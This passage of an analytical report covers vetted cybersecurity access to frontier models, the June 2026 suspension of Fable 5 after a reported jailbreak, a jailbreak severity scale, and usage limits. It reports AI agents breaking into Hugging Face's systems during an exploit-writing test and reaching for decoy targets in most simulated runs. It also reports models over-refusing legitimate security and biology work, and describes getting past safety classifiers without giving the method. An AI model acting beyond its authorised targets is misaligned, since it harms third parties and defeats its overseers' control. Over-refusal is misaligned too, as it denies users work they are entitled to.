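| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced security testing and vulnerability research | GPT-6.2 Astra; GPT-6 Cyber with separate approval |

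### What approval lifts

Anthropic offers the same models in every tier but varies their cybersecurity safeguards. It forbids some activities in all tiers, including extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data. Anthropic also warns that the models may still refuse permitted work from approved customers.

OpenAI's two tiers lift different kinds of safeguard. Blue removes the separate systems that screen requests for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model is still trained to refuse some tasks. For Red, OpenAI trained a separate model, GPT-5.6 Cyber, to refuse less often.

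OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models completed a set of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or combining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with all its safeguards on and 2.0% with Blue approval, while GPT-5.6 Cyber completed 95.0%. Blue approval made almost no difference for this kind of work. It should help more with ordinary defensive tasks, which the model doesn't refuse but the screening systems sometimes block.

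Approved researchers had complained about refusals from the previous specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. It completed only 57.3% of the same requests.

GPT-5.6 Cyber did worse than Sol on some tests. It scored lower on a test of finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI attributed to its shorter reports. Sol with Blue did best on a hard exploit-writing test under the standard limit of 300 turns. Red customers who choose GPT-5.6 Cyber are therefore paying largely for fewer refusals.

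### Logging and limits on use

Anthropic requires data retention for everyone in its programme, except that organisations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos can keep zero data retention (ZDR) for internal work. By default, Anthropic staff can review conversations that its systems flag. OpenAI treats ZDR separately from Daybreak approval. Customers who want ZDR with GPT-6 Cyber must set up Private Safety Processing, the monitoring system described in the previous section, and connect only from internet addresses that OpenAI has approved.

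Both companies limit approval to internal use by default. A bank can test its own systems, but a security firm needs further permission to work for clients. Anthropic accepts applications from firms whose staff use Claude and give clients only the finished work. It also accepts some defensive products, provided the firm's customers can't direct the model or see its raw output. It doesn't yet allow products that let customers prompt the model. Since June, OpenAI has had a partner programme that lets security vendors use its models in what they sell, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026).

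Stolen credentials are especially dangerous here because a thief would get the less restricted model. Until 15 December 2026, Anthropic requires API keys for its Defense Access tier to expire within seven days. After that, it will no longer allow API keys there, and customers will have to sign in another way. OpenAI leaves Daybreak off by default even after it approves a customer. Administrators choose which staff or projects may use it, and in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, users then turn it on themselves.

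### Prices, credits and grants

Anthropic now charges the same for vetted access as for the public version, while OpenAI charges more for its specialised model. The table gives prices per million input and output tokens.

| Restricted access | Price | Public counterpart | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | $25 / $125 | None | – |
| Claude Mythos 5 (June) | $10 / $50 | Claude Fable 5 | $10 / $50 |
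| Claude Mythos 5.2 (November) | $8 / $40 | Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue (August) | $4 / $20 | GPT-5.6 Sol | $4 / $20 |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber with Daybreak Red (August) | $12.50 / $75 | GPT-5.6 Sol | $4 / $20 |

A request with 100,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens cost $2.75 on Mythos Preview and costs 88 cents on Mythos 5.2. At the August prices, the same request cost 44 cents on GPT-5.6 Sol and $1.40 on GPT-5.6 Cyber. The difference between Sol and Cyber is probably larger in practice, because OpenAI says Cyber tends to use more tokens on the same task.

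Part of the gap came from a promotional discount on Sol. Park compared the tiers at launch and gave Blue's output price as $30, which made Red 2.5 times as expensive. Park asked whether the premium reflected the model's usefulness or the liability of selling it. The premium might also cover the cost of training a separate model for relatively few customers. This cost is lower for Anthropic because Mythos and Fable are the same model with different safeguards.

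Paying isn't enough to get access at either company. OpenAI states that a purchase or contract doesn't guarantee approval, which fits a restriction meant to prevent harm. But OpenAI can still charge approved customers more, so GPT-5.6 Cyber could serve both safety and revenue.

Many of the first users paid nothing. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits for Mythos Preview, and only afterwards charged $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Divided equally among the first 50 or so members, the credits would have come to $2 million each, enough for 80 billion input tokens. Anthropic valued the credits at its own prices, so providing them probably cost it much less than $100 million. It also gave $4 million in cash to open-source organisations, with $2.5 million going through the Linux Foundation and the rest to the Apache Software Foundation.

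OpenAI offered $10 million in API credits when it launched its programme. In August, Anthropic announced further grants for open-source security, starting with a few large ones. According to SecurityWeek, the money would pay for fixing known flaws and for scanning and patching methods that other projects could reuse.

### What happens to customers without approval

When someone without approval makes a request that looks like hacking, OpenAI may refuse it, delay it or send it to a fallback model. In OpenAI's example, a user asks GPT-5.5 for a working exploit of a publicly known flaw. The user may see a notice that the system has flagged the chat for possible cybersecurity risk, with a suggestion to rephrase the request and a link to apply for Trusted Access. Or the model may decline and offer defensive help, such as a program that checks whether a computer runs the vulnerable version.

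API customers may get an error instead. OpenAI says approved customers can see the same messages if they use the wrong project, forget to switch Daybreak on or ask for something that still looks too risky.

OpenAI also has GPT-6 Astra refuse a broader range of security requests from accounts the company considers high-risk. Two colleagues with separate accounts could therefore make the same request and only one get an answer.

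Before Astra's launch, OpenAI warned that safety checks could slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long tasks with no apparent connection to security. Some of these checks monitor the model itself for actions that nobody authorised. In ChatGPT or Codex, a user may be able to review the action and continue, but on the API the task stops.

After finding a technical fault in its identity checks, OpenAI removed access from the affected individual Daybreak Blue accounts, which it had already approved, and apologised. These users had to reapply under the current rules, with no guarantee of approval. As with OpenAI's checks on API organisations, an honest applicant who fails may not find out why.

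### GPT-6 Astra and its successors

GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), this means that, with the right tools, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release to strengthen the safeguards.

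Anyone can buy Astra, but the standard version is of limited use for security work. At launch it would review code and fix flaws but would not write even a demonstration exploit, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cybersecurity requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures don't measure how much legitimate work the model refuses.

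On 1 September, OpenAI said it would first give Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers and then extend them to Daybreak Blue. By late November, it had only partly done so, because Blue users got reduced safeguards on Astra only if their organisation also had Red approval. For GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, the request itself has to use Red.

Independent researchers lose the most from this, because individuals can't apply for Red. They can use the older GPT-6 Sol with reduced safeguards or the newer models with standard safeguards. Anthropic's rules are more generous to individuals, who can use Mythos 5.2 if they have Defense Access, but not to develop exploits.

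GPT-6 Cyber, released on 5 November, is available to even fewer customers. OpenAI has offered it first to selected Red customers and plans to extend it to the rest, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026).

### Biology programmes

Approval for cybersecurity work doesn't lift the biology safeguards on Anthropic's Mythos. A penetration tester in the highest tier who asks about virology is subject to the same safeguards as a customer in any other tier.

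According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, life science researchers who need advanced capabilities can apply to the company's separate Life Sciences Verification Program. The programme matters most in fields such as virology and toxicology, where Fable still falls back. On its sign-up page, Anthropic promises only to notify organisations that may be eligible for Mythos.

OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for selected institutions with service agreements. In describing it, OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers". Vetted organisations can apply through *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* to use OpenAI's general models for biology, with a separate application for GPT-Rosalind, its most capable biology model.

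To qualify for the general models, an organisation needs a research purpose that fits its mission. OpenAI accepts a broad range of work, including vaccine development, genomics, public health and supervised teaching. The terms list the permitted activities but not the safeguards OpenAI lifts, so a laboratory can't tell in advance which questions the model will still refuse.

OpenAI's terms also require an organisation to guard against rogue employees by having a way for staff to report misconduct, regular reviews of who has access, and a named person responsible for insider threats. A university may already have most of these arrangements, but a start-up with five scientists probably doesn't. The organisation must tell OpenAI about suspected misuse within 24 hours. OpenAI can suspend access without a refund, and the customer must cover certain third-party claims if someone uses its access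 in breach of the terms.

*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) argues that checking users suits biology better than checking content. Nobody can reliably predict what a new protein will do from its design, so a filter may miss a dangerous protein that doesn't resemble any on its list. The paper proposes a system modelled on banks' checks against money laundering, in which research institutions would vouch for users. This would help because harmful and harmless research use the same words. But independent scientists would need an institution's approval, and identity checks can't reveal what an approved scientist intends.

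### The case for a head start

Both companies argue that defenders need these abilities before attackers get them. If defenders find a flaw first, they can fix it before anyone exploits it. When Anthropic launched Glasswing, it expected similar models to spread soon, possibly to developers less committed to safety.

Imperfect vetting can still help. Suppose 1,000 people apply to use a model to write exploits, and 50 of them intend to attack someone. If vetting rejects 90% of the attackers and 10% of everyone else, 860 people get access, including five attackers. The share of attackers falls from 5% to about 0.6%, but 95 legitimate applicants are also rejected. The seller also knows who each customer is, or at least who they claimed to be, which should discourage some of the remaining attackers.

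The evidence that defenders benefit is substantial. By June, Glasswing's first members had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic had itself used Mythos Preview to find a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw, which the maintainers have fixed, let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it.

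Most of OpenAI's strongest results come from its own researchers rather than approved customers. The researchers used GPT-5.6 Cyber to find two unknown flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, and more than 400 operating system flaws that could give an attacker extra privileges. GPT-6 Cyber later found 81 new flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's maker, classified as high severity and began fixing in releases soon after it got the reports. A technology executive at one customer, the security firm SpecterOps, said that GPT-5.6 Cyber took less than a day to finish work that earlier models had not resolved after weeks of occasional effort.

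Users remain exposed to a flaw until it is fixed. Anthropic acknowledged in June that the bottleneck had moved to verifying, disclosing and patching what its models found. Access to the models therefore helps a large company with many engineers more than a volunteer who maintains a widely used program alone. Money or a ready-made fix may be more useful to the volunteer than another list of flaws, which is a good reason for the grants.

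Some of these benefits are available without vetting. Anthropic says its public models can already review code, fix known problems and sort security alerts. To judge what restricted access adds, one would need to know how many of the 10,000 flaws a public model would have missed.

### Who gets access last

All eleven of Glasswing's launch partners were American, and they included security companies such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, whose smaller competitors had to wait. Organisations spent the next two months lobbying Anthropic for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Axios argued that access to models had become a competitive advantage in cybersecurity, alongside talent and data, and that the AI companies now decided who got access.

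Acceptance can also help a company sell its products. *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported the security vendor's admission to Anthropic's programme as business news. An equally skilled competitor still waiting for a decision would have had no admission to announce.

Starting with large companies made practical sense because a flaw in Windows or Chrome affects far more people than one in a small firm's software. Limited access therefore does more good at Microsoft or Google. This is a better reason for choosing large companies for the first 50 than for keeping others out for months.

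Smaller users have complained more about refusals than about rivals. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates across frontier models. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content* (2026) describes an April incident in which a question to Claude Code about new settings in Git, a common programming tool, returned an error citing Anthropic's rules on cybersecurity. Approval can resolve such cases quickly. A researcher at AppSec Santa (2026) was blocked in the morning and approved by the afternoon. But that was an early application for a lower level of access, and high demand has since pushed Red Team reviews beyond Anthropic's two-week target.

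Applicants outside the United States face further obstacles. Daybreak isn't available in every region. A European firm that wants to test a power grid with Anthropic's highest tier depends on a review that involves the US government, even if its own government and the grid's owner have agreed to the test. The expansion in June to more than 15 countries made this less of a problem, but most countries still had no member. The US government has also influenced access more directly, through the nationality checks covered in the next section. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to about 20 approved organisations.

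In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body of companies and governments might eventually be best placed to run large cybersecurity projects like Glasswing. Such a body could also decide who gets access, which would answer much of the criticism that the seller chooses who benefits. In October, Anthropic instead expanded a programme that it runs itself.

### When approved access goes wrong

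Vetting can fail even when the applicant's identity is real. The contractors who reached Mythos Preview with a stolen API key in April had passed checks by Anthropic's vendors. They weren't customers, but an approved company's employees could do something similar, so Anthropic caps the number of users and requires background checks in its higher tiers.

The model can also go beyond what an honest customer asked it to do. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a test of exploit-writing. OpenAI later simulated the test with decoy targets. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to reach the decoys in 56% of runs, while Astra never did.

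OpenAI built GPT-5.6 Cyber on Sol, though Cyber itself was not involved in the break-in. OpenAI advises approved customers to run Cyber in isolated environments and to use a tool that checks risky actions before the model carries them out. Identity checks do not address this risk, because the model could take a risky action even if the customer has done nothing wrong.

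## Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer on the evening of Friday 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 went on sale. The US government had ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using the two models, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Some American organisations got Mythos 5 back after the government approved them on 26 June. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

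### How the order came about

Amazon, which resells Anthropic's models and is one of the company's largest investors, was testing Fable 5 that week. Its researchers found a way past one of the model's safeguards and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on 11 June in a call with White House officials about something else. Jassy spoke to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent the same day at their suggestion, and added that other companies' frontier models were a concern too. At least five other companies called senior officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

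The two sides give different accounts of the next day. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw Fable. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take down both models because of a national security threat, with no further details. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Anthropic evidently did not withdraw Fable voluntarily, but it is unclear how much warning and explanation it got.

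Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m., according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), and users had lost access by about 10 p.m. The order was an "is informed" letter, which imposes export licence requirements on a company by notifying it directly. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving access to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Lutnick also threatened criminal and civil penalties. The think tank CNAS (2026) describes this as the first use of such powers to restrict an AI model.

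Relations between Anthropic and the government were already poor. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Officials then approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos, but later learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company they suspected of ties to China. Herrera and Nolan cite Washington Post reporting that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable's launch. Amazon's report may therefore have triggered a decision that some officials already wanted.

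### Whether the finding justified the order

Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on less capable models. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration code. Anthropic concluded that the researchers had only got through requests within the classifiers' safety margin, which are probably harmless.

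Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the government had reacted far more strongly than the report justified, and that defenders need this kind of help from AI.

Anthropic's tests are good evidence that the results in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing new. They are less informative about what the method might have produced on harder targets, where weaker models would have failed. Anthropic says the method exposed no abilities unique to Mythos-class models, but it was judging its own product while it was off the market.

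The government has published less of its reasoning. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not reach the level that Mythos had set. On this view, a gap in Fable's safeguards matters more than the same gap in GPT-5.5's, because an attacker who widened it would gain access to a more dangerous model. This worry is coherent, but it depends on whether anyone could have widened the gap.

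In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the order before a congressional committee. He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of the model's spread, S&P Global (2026) reported. When a member asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order, and said the law did not require them to.

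According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers later tested Fable's safeguards from before and after the fix and agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong. If this account is accurate, it is hard to see why the original safeguards called for an emergency order. But strong safeguards can still have one serious gap, and CAISI ran its tests after the decision.

### Checking nationality

Blocking users in other countries would not have satisfied the order, because US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as a "deemed export". Anthropic would have needed to know each user's nationality as well as their location.

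On the API, Anthropic often doesn't know who the user is. Suppose a hospital in Ohio uses a note-taking program that runs on Fable. Anthropic has a contract with the software company, which has a contract with the hospital. To comply, somebody would have had to establish the nationality of every doctor and nurse who used the program. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned customers in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that they might face the same problem, since foreign employees or contractors could reach a controlled model through internal tools and automated agents.

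Identity checks like those for vetted security customers would have helped only a little. Many identity documents, such as driving licences, don't establish citizenship. Checks also take time, but the order took effect at once, and Anthropic said it had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people.

The government's first concession avoided the problem by approving organisations instead of individuals. In a letter on 26 June, Lutnick dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of named entities, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Tech Policy Press reported that the exemption included their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Access to Mythos 5 therefore depended on a person's employer rather than their nationality.

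The order's legal basis is disputed. Anthropic's model stays on its servers, and it is unsettled whether a company exports anything when the model answers a foreigner's prompt, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". Even if Bullock is right, this would not have helped customers much that weekend, because a company facing criminal penalties has good reason to comply with an order before contesting it.

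### What customers lost and kept

Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available, so most customers could carry on with a weaker model, but some projects couldn't. The technology site ServeTheHome's *Anthropic Halts Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes a software development workflow that was making solid progress with Fable but stopped when Anthropic withdrew the model, because Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were much less accurate at the work. Organisations that used Mythos 5 for cyber defence lost it too, including some in allied countries that the approvals of 26 June didn't cover.

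Companies also had to find out where they were using Fable. Greenberg Traurig advised them to check for model names, aliases and routing rules in their own systems and their suppliers' products, because some tools adopt the newest model automatically. It warned that moving work to another model might need a fresh review, since a company may have tested only Fable for a task or promised its clients that it would handle their data in a certain way.

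Customers had used Fable for only three days, so few of them could have come to depend on it. The same order six months after launch would probably have done far more damage.

Some subscribers had paid for a more expensive plan to get Fable. Tech Jacks Solutions' *AI Models News* (2026) reported that Anthropic offered prorated refunds to those who had upgraded between 9 and 14 June, provided they cancelled by 20 June. It said the offer conflicted with Anthropic's standard terms, under which payments are non-refundable, and told readers to check with the company before cancelling. If the report is right, Anthropic offered more than its contract required, but subscribers had to decide while talks with the government were still going on, without knowing that Fable would return 11 days after the deadline.

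API customers pay for what they use, so they stopped paying for Fable when it stopped working. They still had to rebuild their software around another model at their own expense.

Customers probably had little claim to more than that. Anthropic had reserved the right to change its subscription plans at its discretion, and commercial contracts commonly excuse a supplier when a government order prevents it from providing a service. A promise of 99.9% uptime covers technical faults, but it may not cover a model that the seller can't legally provide.

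Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own apps and API on 1 July, after nineteen days. Customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft waited somewhat longer.

### What Anthropic agreed to

With the government's help, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. In the rest, Anthropic says, the model may give an answer that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The figure covers only that technique, so it doesn't measure how well Fable resists jailbreaks in general.

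The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging and sends them to Opus 4.8. Within days, users complained that Fable had become more restricted in coding and would not answer basic biology questions, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. The biology complaints probably concerned the older biology classifier, which Anthropic did not narrow until August.

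Anthropic's own evidence suggests that the new classifier prevented little harm, because Opus 4.8, which takes over when the classifier flags a request, was one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities. But the classifier helped to end the ban, so programmers in effect got Fable back in exchange for more false positives. They got some relief in September, when Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with looser rules on looking for vulnerabilities.

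Anthropic also promised the government more access. Officials will be able to test models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, before general release. Anthropic will tell them about serious jailbreaks, share the fixes for testing, and provide staff and computing capacity for joint research.

These commitments are voluntary. So is the system set up by an executive order of 2 June, which lets companies give the government a model up to 30 days before release. But Kessler told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not use that system. One person familiar with the June order told Axios the result was "a de-facto licensing regime". Earlier testing may delay new models, but it should make customers less likely to lose access to one three days after launch.

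Anthropic opened a programme through which anyone can report cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable without signing a confidentiality agreement. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* called the programme markedly more transparent than usual, but pointed out that it pays nothing and leaves out areas such as biological weapons.

### A scale for judging jailbreaks

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to decide how serious Amazon's finding was. Anthropic therefore began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The table applies the draft's four criteria to an invented finding, in which a tester gets a model to write working attacks on one type of flaw in electronic door locks.

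| Criterion | What raises the score | The invented finding |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The model takes attackers well beyond the tools they already have | High: an expert who needed a week now needs an hour |
| Breadth | The same method works for many targets or kinds of attack | Fairly low: it works on several brands of lock, but only for one type of flaw |
| Ease of weaponisation | Turning the method into an attack takes little effort or skill with AI | High: it works on the first or second try |
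| Discoverability | Attackers can easily obtain the method | Zero: the tester needed months of specialist work and told only the developer |

Anthropic adds the four scores and converts the total into a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), with each level several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers can raise the level, for instance if no fix is likely soon, but they can't lower it.

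The rating can change even if the model doesn't. If someone posts the door-lock method online, its discoverability score rises from zero to the maximum. If free tools can later write the same attacks, the capability gain falls to zero, which ends the scoring and puts the finding at level 0. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that revealed it before it became public in December 2021 would have been serious, but today any scanner can detect the flaw.

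On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding would probably have scored zero for capability gain and so been rated level 0. That rating makes sense if weaker models can do everything the method allows. It also means that Anthropic proposed a scale that would have given little weight to the jailbreak that led to its product being taken off the market. The government could accept the scale and still dispute the score, because the score depends on which tasks the testers compare and which other models they use. Independent testing would help more here than more detailed scoring rules.

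The security newsletter Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the draft to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rank software flaws. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026), by November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, had proposed its own CVSS-style rating based on capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. An industry scale could give officials and companies a common vocabulary, but it would not prevent the Commerce Department from sending another letter.

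### Depending on a hosted model

Customers who run their work on a hosted model depend on the seller's legal position as well as its servers. ServeTheHome concluded that important automated work needs a router, software that can send requests to a different model when the first is unavailable. Tech Jacks Solutions similarly advised companies not to build systems that can use only one model. Such advice is much more common than evidence of how many buyers followed it.

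A router is useful only if another model can do the job, and ServeTheHome found that Opus could not. By July, customers had a stronger alternative, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, Willison (2026) attributed Anthropic's decision to keep Fable in some subscriptions to competition from Sol.

A second American supplier also gives less protection than it seems to. Suppose each of two suppliers has a 4% chance of having to withdraw its best model in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance that both do so is 0.16%. But if one percentage point of that 4% comes from orders that would apply to every American developer, the chance rises to about 1.1%, nearly seven times as high. The June order named only Anthropic, so a customer who switched to OpenAI would have been safe, but the next order may not be as narrow.

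Customers who run a model with published weights on their own machines avoid this risk, because no one else can switch off their copy. ServeTheHome called the suspension a wake-up call about running models locally, especially for critical work. Customers who do this have to pay for the hardware, accept a model that may be less capable, and take over the safety monitoring that the seller would otherwise do.

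Governments outside the United States face a similar choice, since their hospitals and banks lost Fable through a decision they had no say in. *Fable's Return and Fallout* argues that such countries now have a strong incentive to build their own frontier models or turn to less restrictive partners. The article discloses that its publisher, DeepLearning.AI, is connected to the dispute through its founder, Andrew Ng, who sits on Amazon's board.

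## Usage limits and metered access

Customers of a hosted model share the seller's computers, so the seller limits how much each customer can use. Anthropic sets per-minute limits and monthly spending caps on its API and weekly allowances for subscriptions, and it offers usage credits for anything beyond those allowances. It gives safety reasons for some of these limits, but scarce computing capacity and cost explain most of them better.

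### Limits on the API

Anthropic caps each customer's requests, input tokens and output tokens per minute, with separate caps for each class of model. The allowance refills continuously, so a customer who runs out can soon send a little more.

Limited computing capacity seems to be the main reason for the limits. Fable's lower token limits look like rationing, though they could also be a precaution because Fable is more dangerous than Opus. A clearer sign is that Anthropic's limits exclude input that its system has already processed and stored. Reusing that input saves computing but doesn't make a harmful request less harmful, so a safety limit would have no reason to exempt it.

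For heavy users, the monthly spending cap usually matters more than the per-minute rate limits. At Fable 5.1's prices, a customer on the lowest standard tier who used the full input and output allowance every minute would spend $10 a minute and reach the $500 cap in 50 minutes. On the highest standard tier, the $200,000 cap would last about 42 hours.

Anthropic says its usage limits are meant to reduce accidental overspending and share resources fairly. Its monthly spending caps are unlikely to be meant to raise revenue, because they stop customers who want to spend more. The caps also limit the damage from a stolen API key, and customers can reduce that damage further by setting lower limits for individual workspaces. The largest customers have no monthly cap, but they must arrange their limits with Anthropic's staff.

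### Weekly allowances

Subscriptions create a different problem because heavy users pay the same as light ones. On 28 August 2025, Anthropic added weekly limits to its Pro and Max plans, on top of the existing five-hour limit. According to Tech.co's *New Rate Limit Introduced For Anthropic’s Claude*, the limits mainly targeted people who ran Claude Code "continuously in the background, 24/7", shared accounts or resold access. Futurism's *Claude Code Red* reports Anthropic's statement that one user had consumed "tens of thousands in model usage" on a $200 plan. If that means at least $20,000, the usage was worth at least 100 times the plan's price.

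The five-hour limit could not prevent a program that runs continuously from using far more than a person does. A week has 33 full five-hour windows, and the program can use up the allowance in all of them. Someone who works eight hours a day from Monday to Friday might use ten. A weekly limit removes most of that difference.

Anthropic openly acknowledged the cost of round-the-clock use and did not accuse those users of doing harm. It called their projects "remarkable" and said it wanted to support them. The only safety-related issues were account sharing and reselling, which also cost Anthropic money.

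The current plans offer no volume discount. Pro costs $20, Max costs $100 for five times Pro's weekly allowance, and Ultra costs $200 for ten times Pro's. Subscribers to the more expensive plans get other advantages, including priority when traffic is high and, most importantly, Fable.

On 30 October 2026, Anthropic dropped the five-hour limit for verified Ultra accounts. Newer accounts keep the limit until Anthropic has verified them, to guard against fraud and abuse, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026). Verification is automatic and uses account and payment records, and confirming a phone number at checkout isn't enough, according to 林's *Claude更名Ultra，已驗證帳號取消五小時額度限制* (2026).

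Of all the subscription limits, this one is the most plausible safeguard, because it depends on who the customer is and paying more doesn't lift it. But the fraud argument explains only why unverified accounts keep the limit, not why Anthropic removed it for everyone else that week. A day earlier, OpenAI had doubled the allowances on its own expensive plans.

### Fable's place in subscriptions

Anthropic changed the terms for Fable 5 several times in its first six weeks:

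| Period in 2026 | Terms for subscribers |
|---|---|
| 9–12 June | Part of Pro, Max, Team and some Enterprise plans at no extra cost; Anthropic planned to require credits from 23 June |
| 1–19 July | Up to half the weekly allowance on the same plans; Anthropic postponed the switch to credits from 7 July to 12 July and then to 19 July |
| From 20 July | Up to half the weekly allowance on Max and Team premium seats; credits only on Pro and Team standard seats |

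The June suspension cut the first period short. The 20 July terms also apply to Fable 5.1 and 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan*, although subscribers on eligible plans got some extra use for a limited time after Fable 5.2 launched. Fable uses the allowance faster than other models, so half the allowance covers less than half the usual amount of work.

At launch, Anthropic attributed the planned switch to limited computing capacity. It expected demand to be very high and hard to predict, and said it would put Fable back into subscriptions when it had enough capacity. In July it acknowledged that demand had been difficult to manage and that this had frustrated users. The Decoder thought the return of Fable to some plans probably had to do with competition, because OpenAI's new GPT-5.6 Sol performed about as well and cost a third as much. Willison agreed about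 the competition but accepted that capacity was the reason for the original plan, and wondered whether Anthropic would now have to cut back on training new models.

Capacity was probably a real constraint, but it can't have been equally tight everywhere. Anthropic raised weekly limits in Claude Code by 50% from 13 May to 31 August, according to its *Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion*. It was therefore giving away extra use of its models while it rationed Fable.

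Revenue seems to have played a part in Anthropic's decision to remove Fable from the Pro plan but keep it on Max, because losing Fable gives Pro subscribers a reason to move from a $20 plan to a $100 one. Limited capacity does not fully explain the decision. Subscribers to both plans pay the same for each unit of weekly use, so Anthropic could have let Pro subscribers spend half of their smaller allowance on Fable at about the same cost per dollar of revenue. There may be so many Pro subscribers, though, that their total demand would have been too high.

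Safety doesn't seem to have played any role in setting the usage limits. A Pro subscriber who buys credits gets the same Fable, with the same classifiers, as an Ultra subscriber.

### Subscriptions in outside tools

Some programmers use their own Claude subscriptions to run Claude in other companies' software. They pay a flat monthly fee for work that the API would bill by the token.

Anthropic planned a change in 2026 to how third-party apps and two of its own products draw on subscription limits. The two products are the Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, and a command that runs Claude from a script. Anthropic paused the plan on 15 June, and all three continued to draw on subscription limits, according to its *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan*. An October update confirms this for the two Anthropic products but doesn't mention third-party apps.

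Also in October, Anthropic began giving subscribers monthly API credits, worth $100 on Max, $200 on Ultra and up to $500 on Team. On Max and Ultra, the credits equal the price of the subscription. Subscribers can spend them on automated work run with an API key, but not on extra use of the Claude apps, which requires the separate usage credits.

The motive is most likely cost. A flat price works only if many subscribers use less than their full allowance, and an automated tool can use all of it every week. A safety reason is harder to find, since a customer who can't use a subscription in an outside tool can send the same requests to the same model through the API. With the October credits, Anthropic seems to be encouraging heavy users to move to the API, where it bills them by the token once the credits run out.

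### OpenAI and Google

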